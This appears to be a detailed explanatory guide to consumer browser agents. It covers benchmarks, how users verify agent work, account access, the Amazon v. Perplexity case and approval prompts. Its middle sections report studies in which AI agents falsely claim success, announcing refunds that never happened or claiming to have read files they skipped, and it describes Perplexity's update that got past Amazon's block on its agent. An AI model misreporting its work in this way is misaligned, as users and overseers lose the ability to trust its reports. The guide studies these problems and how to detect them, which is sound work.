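GPT-6.1 Sol would be the sensible choice for most people because it cost 17 cents per attempt, compared with $1.01 for GPT-6 Astra. Averages for the five harnesses ranged only from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw. The OpenClaw Foundation has an interest in that comparison, though a lead of 2.3 points has little promotional value. The choice of harness can matter more for a particular model, and 張 reports differences of almost 10 points.

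### Tests of consumer products

Benchmarks usually test a model in a harness chosen by researchers, which may behave differently from the extension in someone's browser. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* covered the company Decodo's comparison of 45 products. Claude for Chrome scored 18 out of 20 and the ChatGPT Chrome Extension scored 14.

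A product could lose points for poor documentation, so these scores are not success rates of 90% and 70%. Lagonsin (2026) explains in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* that Decodo first scored how clearly each company's public documents described ten functions, then tested selected claims. In the practical tests, some agents got through much of a purchase but failed at the final step. Transactions had the lowest average score, 0.43 out of 2.

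There is less independent evidence about Chrome's auto browse. When Google launched the feature, The Decoder questioned whether it would work as advertised and pointed to The Verge's December 2025 tests of other AI browsers, in which no browser handled complex tasks reliably. Those tests predate auto browse and are now a year old, so they are weak evidence about the current version.

### What the benchmarks leave out

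Ordinary requests often involve several sites. The conference user has her notes in one tab and the form in another, and might also want the agent to check her calendar. *CAP* (2026) found no earlier benchmark that combined tasks spanning several sites, complicated controls, and pages that are hard to read visually. Many tests also state the goal more completely than people do, so their results understate the problem of unclear requests.

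Another gap is that ClawBench starts each run with a new browser profile. Someone using an agent in her own browser may already be logged in to her accounts, and sites may be less likely to block her, so ClawBench's success rate could be too low for some ordinary tasks. It could be too high for others, because ClawBench excludes tasks that require a code from a phone, an identity check or a payment it can't safely intercept.

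Most tests also leave the agent to work alone. A real user can answer a question, enter a code or correct a wrong choice, which should raise the share of tasks eventually completed. Users can also change their minds halfway through a task, which few benchmarks test.

Studies of people using agents in their own lives are still rare. In one from September 2026, eight blind people used an agent for three weeks across 12 applications. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) reports that GPT-5 succeeded on 52.5% of the commands that the researchers evaluated. The agent sometimes lost track of the user's conditions or didn't know when to stop, and an agent has to get both right to handle the conference request. The sample was small and GPT-5 is an old model, but these users had more to gain than most from an agent that works.

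The user can test the agent herself on a task she repeats. The workshop workflow stops before submitting, so she can try it several times without registering for anything. Five correct forms in a row would be encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent with a success rate of only 55% would manage that about one time in 20. Twenty in a row would be equally strong evidence that the rate is above 86%, but that many tests would take her as long as filling in the form herself for a year.

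## How users check work they cannot read as code

Testing an agent on five or 20 forms is worthwhile only if the user can tell whether a form has been completed correctly. She has to check whether the agent did what it reports, whether it did what she asked, and whether the result is what she wanted. The answers can differ. For example, the agent might accurately report that it selected a standard ticket, and the ticket might match her request as written, but she may have wanted to attend a workshop that it doesn't include.

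The evidence for each answer is spread across the trace, the completed form and, once the user has submitted the form, the confirmation page and receipt. The trace is the record an agent shows of its plan, actions, reasons and screenshots.

| Evidence | Did the agent do what it reports? | Did it do what she asked? | Is it what she wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed form | Shows the meal and card it selected | Shows whether the price allows the work card | Shows the ticket, which she can still change |
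| Trace | Shows which pages it opened | Shows whether it found the event in her notes | May show tickets it passed over |
| Confirmation page | Shows that the registration went through | Shows the event and the date | Shows what she will get, though changes may now cost money |
| Receipt | Shows the amount charged | Shows which card paid | Shows any extras she didn't want |

The table leaves out the agent's closing message because that is the claim she needs to check. If a receipt arrived before she submitted the form, it would prove that the agent had ignored her last instruction.

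### False reports of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer-service agents told simulated customers with the records in the company's database. An airline agent might announce a $686 refund when the database contained no refund. Agents built on eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs, and 616 of those failures, or 36%, ended with a false claim of success. That share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

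A user doesn't know which runs have failed, so she needs to know what share of success messages are false. If every successful run also ended with a success message, that share would be about 7% here.

False claims made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the service independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check them, but telephone support was the only area where the customer could do this, and it may have differed in other ways.

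More recent models also misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing collections of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it hadn't. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted faults, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

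The researchers chose long, scattered files after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably cause the problem, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. But an agent asked to compare every hotel in a town could stop early in the same way, and the user couldn't tell from a list of five good hotels.

Agents can also treat a finished step as a finished task. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the inaccurate claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported that a program should start normally, although it had tested the program without its real services. Another 71 claims were about conditions that the code didn't handle as promised, the kind of error that could break the $200 rule. On the web, an agent might click "Submit" and report that the registration succeeded even though the page shows an error message.

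### What people miss in a trace

A trace should help users catch these errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's prototype agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already somewhat familiar with agents, so most users would probably find the work harder.

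In the first study, people ran three tasks at once: adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart, listing a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could change the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts.

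In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant could have found the mistake by looking at the cart.

The aquarium errors were harder to spot. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and one of them happened to be watching at the right time. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and many looked beyond the final answer only if something in it seemed wrong.

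For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could still open the original trace.

| Display | What it contained | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, as boxes and arrows | 39% | 57% | 6 min 31 s |
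| Citation | A short explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8 min 45 s |

Each display had its own three tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants also took longest with the specification and went back to the original trace most often, because the checklist gave them little idea of the order of events.

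The third study tested a design that combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original trace for four and the new design for the other four.

The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages relative to how widely individual results vary:

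g = c × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures the spread of the results, and c is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. Participants who identified a wrong answer took 41.2 seconds less on average with the new design, and the standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives −0.67, and multiplying by c gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, regardless of sign.

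| Measure | Original trace | New design | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide because the study was small, and the one for time includes zero, so the new design may not be faster. It also didn't help people catch more errors, since the published averages imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants accepting two more correct answers.

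People therefore missed as many errors as before and were more confident when they missed them. The green ticks beside requirements may have contributed to this. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so they also appeared beside requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." This is a good way to judge a plan, but an agent can still make a mistake in one step of a good plan. For example, "Open the form, read the price and compare it with $200" is an accurate description whether the agent read the total or the subtotal. Shorter descriptions are more likely to omit the detail that matters, which may be why participants did worst with the flowchart.

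Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest. In the third study, most verified the agent's arithmetic, and some then missed an error elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic does not reveal whether one of the prices is a guess.

People also used the agent's process to find real errors, so hiding it wouldn't solve the problem. One participant rejected an answer after seeing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required.

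Knowing how to program helps people check an agent's work, but they can still miss many faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 36 people who knew at least basic Python each used an AI agent to produce six short programs. Participants knew from the start that the supplied tests covered only basic functions. Two of each person's programs contained a fault that the tests didn't detect. Participants missed the fault in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

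Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on programs whose faults they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those whose faults they did not fix. An obvious failure made them more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came right after the failure, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said that at work they relied on spot checks rather than checking everything.

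### Planning together

Magentic-UI lets the user edit the plan before work begins, which might make her a better judge of it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this idea with 248 people and a simulated assistant. The six tasks included paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, and others could do both or neither.

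The researchers counted trust in a plan as appropriate if someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. This happened about half the time, whether or not people could edit the plan, because they usually trusted plans of both kinds. For the three tasks that started with good plans, trust was appropriate at least 75% of the time in every group, but for the three with flawed plans it never exceeded 27%.

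One flawed plan put two currency exchanges into a single step, and the assistant then carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it succeeded. Editing made the good plans slightly worse on average. Correcting individual actions helped noticeably in one task, planning a trip to Japan, where the success rate rose from about 5% to more than 20%.

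The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model. Current models would write better plans, but their remaining mistakes might be harder to see, so there is little reason to expect people to judge the plans better. A plan is more useful to the conference user as a chance to add what she forgot than as proof that the form will be right.

### When the user's criteria change

Even a perfect record of the agent's work doesn't show whether the user likes the result, and her view may change while the agent works. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, several people added food to their order after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format after seeing the first result. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

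People change their criteria partly because they don't know what is available until the agent finds it. The aquarium's prices varied by day, which the request hadn't mentioned. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price.

The conference user may likewise decide on the workshop only after seeing it on the form, so she can't reliably judge the finished form against her original sentence. If she tells the agent about the workshop, it has to update the request and recheck the total against $200. Participants wanted agents to show clearly what had changed in a revised plan, and to let them correct one step and continue from there.

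### Listing assumptions

A list of assumptions helps users check how the agent filled in the parts of a request they left open. For the conference, it might include "I chose the standard ticket" and "I put Kate on the badge". She can confirm or reject each line without searching through screenshots. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study liked the lists, and some used them to find errors. Three disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them.

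However, the researchers wrote those lists by hand. A real agent would have to identify its own assumptions, including any website defaults it left unchanged. Two participants became suspicious when a list was short or empty, which was sensible because an agent that lists no assumptions about a one-sentence request has almost certainly missed some.

### Evidence from the website itself

Anyone who looked at the cart would have seen the pizza error. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built *HANSEL*, a system that takes users straight to that kind of evidence. They first examined 96 runs by web agents and found that, of about 12 steps in an average run, only about three mattered for checking the answer. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages the agent relied on. It then reopens them as working web pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted.

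In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, a different city. With HANSEL, a user can see the wrong location on the page and correct it there. If an agent answers from memory without consulting any website, HANSEL has no pages to show, which the user can take as a warning.

Fourteen people, most of whom had never used an AI agent, each checked eight answers. Half were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer each time.

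| Measure | Answer, source links and trace | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Time for correctly completed tasks | 168 s | 130 s |
| Right answer submitted | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Right answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The gain in speed was statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not. Participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, as it had with Magentic-UI's new design. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps. HANSEL also misses about 14% of the pages that people considered relevant. Even so, a page from the website is better evidence than the agent's description of it, because the user can see things on the page that the agent overlooked.

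All these tasks involved looking something up. When a task changes something, the best evidence is the site's own record, such as the cart, the list of bookings or the "sent" folder. The user should open it herself, since a link from the agent may lead to the wrong page.

### A second model as verifier

A second AI model can check the first one's work without the boredom that affects human reviewers, but a confident closing message can still mislead it. Advani had five models read customer-service runs and sort false successes from real ones. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, even with a full description of the task. The models tended to treat confident wording as a sign of success.

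A much simpler program, trained on the word patterns in earlier runs, caught more of the false successes. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the program caught 72% of them and the best model caught 13%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms. It would also need new training examples for other kinds of task, so a company with thousands of similar conversations could use it, but not a person with one conference form.

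Verifiers work better when they rely less on the agent's account. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe one for web tasks that works in several stages:

1. It turns the request into a list of criteria before it sees what the agent did, so the agent's choices can't influence the list.
2. It finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
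3. It scores the criteria, and where a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot takes precedence.
4. It looks separately for side effects, such as a warranty that the user didn't ask for.
5. It decides whether the user would consider the task done.

The verifier gives separate scores for how well the agent worked and whether the user got what she asked for. An agent that does everything right until a login page blocks it can get full marks for its work and still fail on the result. According to Rosset and colleagues, the verifier wrongly passed 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge, the judge from Online-Mind2Web. The verifier agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

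*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the application itself and can decline to give a verdict. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld, it judged 78% of the runs and was correct on 88.7% of those. A model that only read the record of each run judged all of them and was correct on 73.4%. Treating every refusal as a verdict of "fail" lowers VeriCUA's accuracy to 79.5%, still above the other model's. Refusals can also help the user. If the verifier can't tell whether the price includes tax, for example, she knows which line of the form to read.

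Neither design can determine what the user wanted. Rosset and colleagues assume that someone who asks for a table through one booking site would accept a table booked through another, because the table is what matters. Many diners would, but a conference-goer might object to a ticket bought from a reseller, particularly if she later needs a refund.

### Restating code in plain English

When an agent has written a program, the user could ask for a plain-English version of each line. Direct evidence that this helps people check web tasks is lacking. The closest evidence comes from the spreadsheet study by Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, where restated steps exposed a wrong column. A participant in the Magentic-UI studies likened the list of requirements to a database search written in ordinary language, and found the list helpful for judging whether the task made sense.

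The description that users check has to come from the code that actually ran. If the agent only explains what it meant to do, it may repeat its mistake in the explanation. The description should also include the values that the program read. If the program misreads a total of $1,150 as $1, "Use the work card if the total is under $200" still describes the rule accurately but doesn't reveal the error. Users who can't read code could spot it if the description said, "I read the total as $1, so I chose the work card."

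## Which accounts and websites the agent may use

To select the work card on the conference form, the agent needs access to the user's notes, the organisers' website and the card. The user decides how much of this access to give, but even if she gives all of it, the website may not allow agents.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The easiest way to give an agent access to a user's accounts is to let it work in the browser she uses every day. An agent she started to fill in one form could then also open her email or order groceries, unless a setting prevents it. The agent's requests come from her usual computer and carry her cookies, so websites often can't distinguish its clicks from hers.

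The agent can also use a separate browser, as in Operator and Magentic-UI, where the user takes over to log in. OpenAI said at Operator's launch that the agent took no screenshots while the user had control. If the browser runs on the AI company's computers, the device is unfamiliar to the site, which may require a code or block it.

The third way is a connector, which links the agent to a service's API. Many connectors use a standard called OAuth, which works like this:

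1. The user clicks "connect", and the agent's software sends her to the service's own login page.
2. The service lists the permissions that the agent's software has asked for.
3. If she agrees, the service issues an access token, a long string of characters that stands for those permissions.
4. The agent's software sends the token with each request, and the service refuses anything the token doesn't cover.

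Google's calendar service has one permission for reading events and another for changing them. Tokens often expire within hours, but many services also issue a second token that renews the first, so a connection can last for months if nobody removes it.

| | Her own browser | A separate browser | A connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Any site where she is logged in, unless a setting blocks it | Public pages, and the accounts she logs in to there | The data and actions that the token covers |
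| What the site sees | Her usual browser and account | Her account on an unfamiliar device, perhaps in a data centre | A named app using the API on her behalf |
| How she withdraws access | She turns off the extension | She logs out there, or ends that session in her account settings | She removes the app in the service's settings |
| Passwords | The agent doesn't need them where she is already logged in | She types them while she has control | She types them on the service's own page |
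| Card details | The agent may be able to pay with a saved card without seeing its number | She types them, or the site has a saved card | The agent can pay only if the service offers that permission |

A connector usually gives the agent the least access, but the available permissions depend on the service, so a user who wants to share one day of her calendar may have to share all of it. A small conference's website probably has no connector, so there she has to choose between the two kinds of browser.

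### The least access the request needs

Under the rule security engineers call least privilege, a person or program gets only the access a task requires, and only until the task is done. The conference request needs very little access.

| Part of the request | Access the agent needs | Access it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| "Register me" | The registration site, her name and her email address | Her inbox and contacts |
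| "for the conference in these notes" | One document, to read | Her other documents and tabs |
| "choose the vegetarian meal" | The meal menu on the form | Anything else about her diet or health |
| "use my work card if it costs under $200" | The option to select one saved card | The card's number, her other cards and her bank account |
| "stop before you submit" | None | The ability to submit the form |

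She can get close to this by making a new browser profile, which has its own cookies, and logging in only to the registration site. She can paste the conference's name into the request so the agent doesn't need her notes. If the site has no saved card, she can leave the payment fields empty and type the card number after the agent stops.

The last row of the table is the hardest to achieve. Browser agents generally get permission for a whole site, so one that can click "Vegetarian" can also click "Submit". Her instruction to stop therefore depends on the model obeying it, unless the product blocks that click or asks her to approve it. The price limit also depends on the model. If her employer can issue a virtual card with a $200 limit, the bank will refuse a larger charge even if the agent misreads the total.

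### Settings in the products

The ChatGPT extension has a Chat mode for reading pages and a Work mode for acting on them. Chat would be enough to compare hotel prices, and it can't book a room by mistake. It still gives the model whatever is on the pages, which is a privacy concern if one of the tabs contains medical results.

OpenAI's discontinued Atlas browser could also run its agent logged out of the user's accounts. This mode suits tasks that need only public pages. It would also work for the conference form if the organisers let people register without an account.

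Users of Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension can grant it permissions for individual sites and later revoke them. When Anthropic began testing the extension in August 2025, it blocked whole categories of sites, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. Administrators of company accounts can turn the extension off for everyone or set lists of allowed and blocked sites. For example, an employer could allow the site of the travel agency it uses and block its payroll system, whatever employees tell the agent to do.

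A list of allowed sites takes care to write. The conference's website may send visitors to a ticketing company for the form, so a list with only the conference's address would stop the agent halfway. Allowing a large shop so the agent can look up a price may also let it see past orders and home addresses.

Google tries to build a narrower list for each task. In December 2025 it described a design for Chrome in which the agent can read some sites, can read and act on others, and can't use sites unrelated to the task. Chrome asks the user before the agent signs in with a saved password, and doesn't reveal the password to the model. This is less work for users than maintaining a list themselves, but it depends on software correctly judging which sites a request involves.

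### Payments that record what the user allowed

When an agent pays with a saved card, the shop receives an ordinary card payment, which doesn't include any spending limit the user set, such as $200. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, adds that information through mandates, which are digital records of what the user has authorised.

The user approves a mandate with a digital signature. Her phone or computer holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a code from the mandate's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and changing "$200" to "$2,000" would make the check fail.

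AP2's original design has different mandates for a buyer who is present and one who isn't. If the user is at the screen, the shop prepares a cart with the items and the final price, and she signs that cart. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs an intent mandate in advance. A simplified one for the conference might contain:

```
Buy:      one standard ticket to this conference
Limit:    less than $200, including tax
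Expires:  Friday at 18:00
Signed:   [code made with the user's key]
```

When the agent finds a ticket, it presents the mandate, and the shop and payment companies can compare the purchase with the mandate's terms. The card network and the bank also receive a record that an agent took part. For this request, signing the cart would be better, because the user wants to see the form before she pays. It would also settle the question of tax, since she would be approving the final amount.

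A valid signature proves that someone used her key to approve those terms, but not that she read them or wanted a standard ticket. It may still be useful evidence in a dispute over who should pay. A mandate also restrains an agent only where something checks it, so the same agent could still pay $230 with a saved card at an ordinary checkout.

More than 60 organisations backed AP2 at its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. That figure doesn't measure how many shops accept mandates or how many purchases have been made with them. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced a competing scheme in the same month, in which a payment token works only for a particular seller and up to a set amount. A user filling in a small conference's form will probably find an ordinary card field.

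### How websites recognise agents

Some website operators want agents to visit, as Shopify's adoption of WebMCP shows. Others prohibit agents in their terms of service, the contract that users accept when they open an account or use the site. To enforce that rule, an operator first has to recognise which visitors are agents.

Browsers send each site a short piece of text called a user-agent string, which names the browser. An agent's developer can add the agent's name to it, but any program can send any name. Sites also look for signs of automation, such as unusually fast clicking or an IP address that belongs to a data centre. These methods can block a person by mistake, and they work poorly on an agent running in someone's everyday browser.

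Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare has promoted since 2025, replaces the unverified name with a signature. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its own website and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and the site it visits uses the public key to check who sent them. Each signature covers the visited site's address and expires quickly, which makes a copied signature hard to reuse. OpenAI adopted the method for ChatGPT's agent in 2025.

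The signature identifies the company that operates the agent, but doesn't show whether the user authorised the purchase. Signing also works better for agents on a company's own servers than for those in a user's browser, because a secret key included in an extension would soon leak. It also lets a site reliably identify and block an agent, so developers who expect a refusal have a reason not to sign.

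### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity faced that choice with Comet, its AI browser. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

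Amazon says in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon says it contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and later sent a letter demanding that the company stop. It sued in a federal court in California in November.

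Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued in its complaint that Perplexity's trespass was no less unlawful just because it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying and defended users' right to choose an assistant. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), its legal argument was that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers.

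An earlier ruling supported Amazon's position. Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's social media accounts, and its users had willingly shared their Facebook logins. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing after it received a letter telling it to stop. If that reasoning applied to Comet, a customer's permission would not be enough.

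Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, on 9 March 2026. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had allowed (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's password-protected areas and told it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

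Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could go to the appeals court. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, so Comet's users could keep using it to shop on Amazon during the appeal.

At the hearing in June, the judges were unsure what to compare the Assistant with. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said that a 1986 law was "not really built" for AI, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity had itself described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

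#### The August ruling

The three judges cancelled the injunction on 4 August without choosing between these comparisons. Under the test they applied, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The outcome of the appeal depended on whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

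In the court's account of Comet, the user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The browser then carries out that step on Amazon's site. The court took much of this account from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined in support of Perplexity.

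The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court held that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. The California claim failed for the same reason. In Power Ventures, the court had assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook's servers and focused on whether it had permission.

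The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an AI browser, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

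Amazon reasonably argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive, since they directed the Assistant's actions inside customers' accounts. The court's answer depends on which computer contacts the site, and much less on which one works out the next click. If the agent ran in a browser on the AI company's servers, it could follow the same request and choose the same product, but the company's computer would contact Amazon. Lawyers at WSGR, a firm that advises technology companies, therefore recommend that developers avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. That advice favours agents that run in users' everyday browsers, where they can usually reach the most accounts.

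The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left other kinds of claims open and confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Those terms could matter more than the hacking law, the CFAA. Ropes & Gray cites LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA in 2022, but a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

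Customers have also accepted Amazon's terms. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks how the ruling affects them if they are the ones accessing the site. He sees a risk that people will break contracts by accident if every site writes its own rules about agents, but he also asks why the law shouldn't support a company that has clearly said it doesn't want agents. The conference user could break a contract by accident too, though on a smaller scale, because few people read a ticketing company's terms before filling in a form.

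#### Amazon turns to contract law

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, and the court refused on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted the company's statements. Proving this could weaken the factual basis of the August ruling, which relied on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's.

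*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent's access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

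Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Both could be true, because Meta also said that it keeps what users share in secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. A user who doesn't want to rely on that storage needs an agent that lets her log in herself.

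Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason as well as a security reason to keep agents out, and better identification would not remove the commercial one. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well as Meta's.

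The August ruling cancelled only a temporary injunction, so it did not end the lawsuit. When Amazon filed its amended complaint, no court had decided whether the company's terms of service could keep Comet's Assistant out of its store.

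## Who approves each action, the user or an automated check

Once an agent can use a site and select a card, either the user or an automated check has to decide whether each action goes ahead. Many products use an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one action before it happens. The user might approve every action, only the plan, or only consequential actions such as payments, messages and deletions. She can instead leave the decision to an automated check, a separate AI model or rule that allows or blocks actions.

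Suppose the conference registration takes eight actions: reading the notes, searching for the event, opening the form, typing the user's name and email address, and choosing the ticket, meal and card. Registering 40 colleagues would take 242 actions, because the agent would need to read the notes and search only once but repeat the other six actions for each person.

| What the user approves | Interruptions for one form | Interruptions for 40 colleagues | A mistake she could miss |
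|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 8 | 242 | Any of them, once she stops reading |
| The plan | 1 | 1 | The agent reads the price before tax |
| Consequential actions | 1, for the card | 40 | The agent picks a ticket without lunch |
| Nothing, because a check decides | 0, unless it blocks something | 0, unless it blocks something | Any action the check wrongly allows |

She submits her own form in all four cases, so "stop before you submit" works like an approval prompt that she wrote in advance.

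One compromise is to ask the user only about consequential actions, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends something close to this. The agent would log low-risk browsing without asking, but would generally need to show a preview or get approval before high-impact actions. It would also favour reversible steps, such as saving an email as a draft.

It is hard to decide which actions should need the user's approval. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. OpenAI's Operator asked before placing an order, but it chose between several valid options without asking, which frustrated participants. An agent could also accept a pre-ticked paid extra without asking, well before any prompt about payment. Supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, though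 often because people stopped the agent altogether when it did something unexpected.

### Choosing when to interrupt

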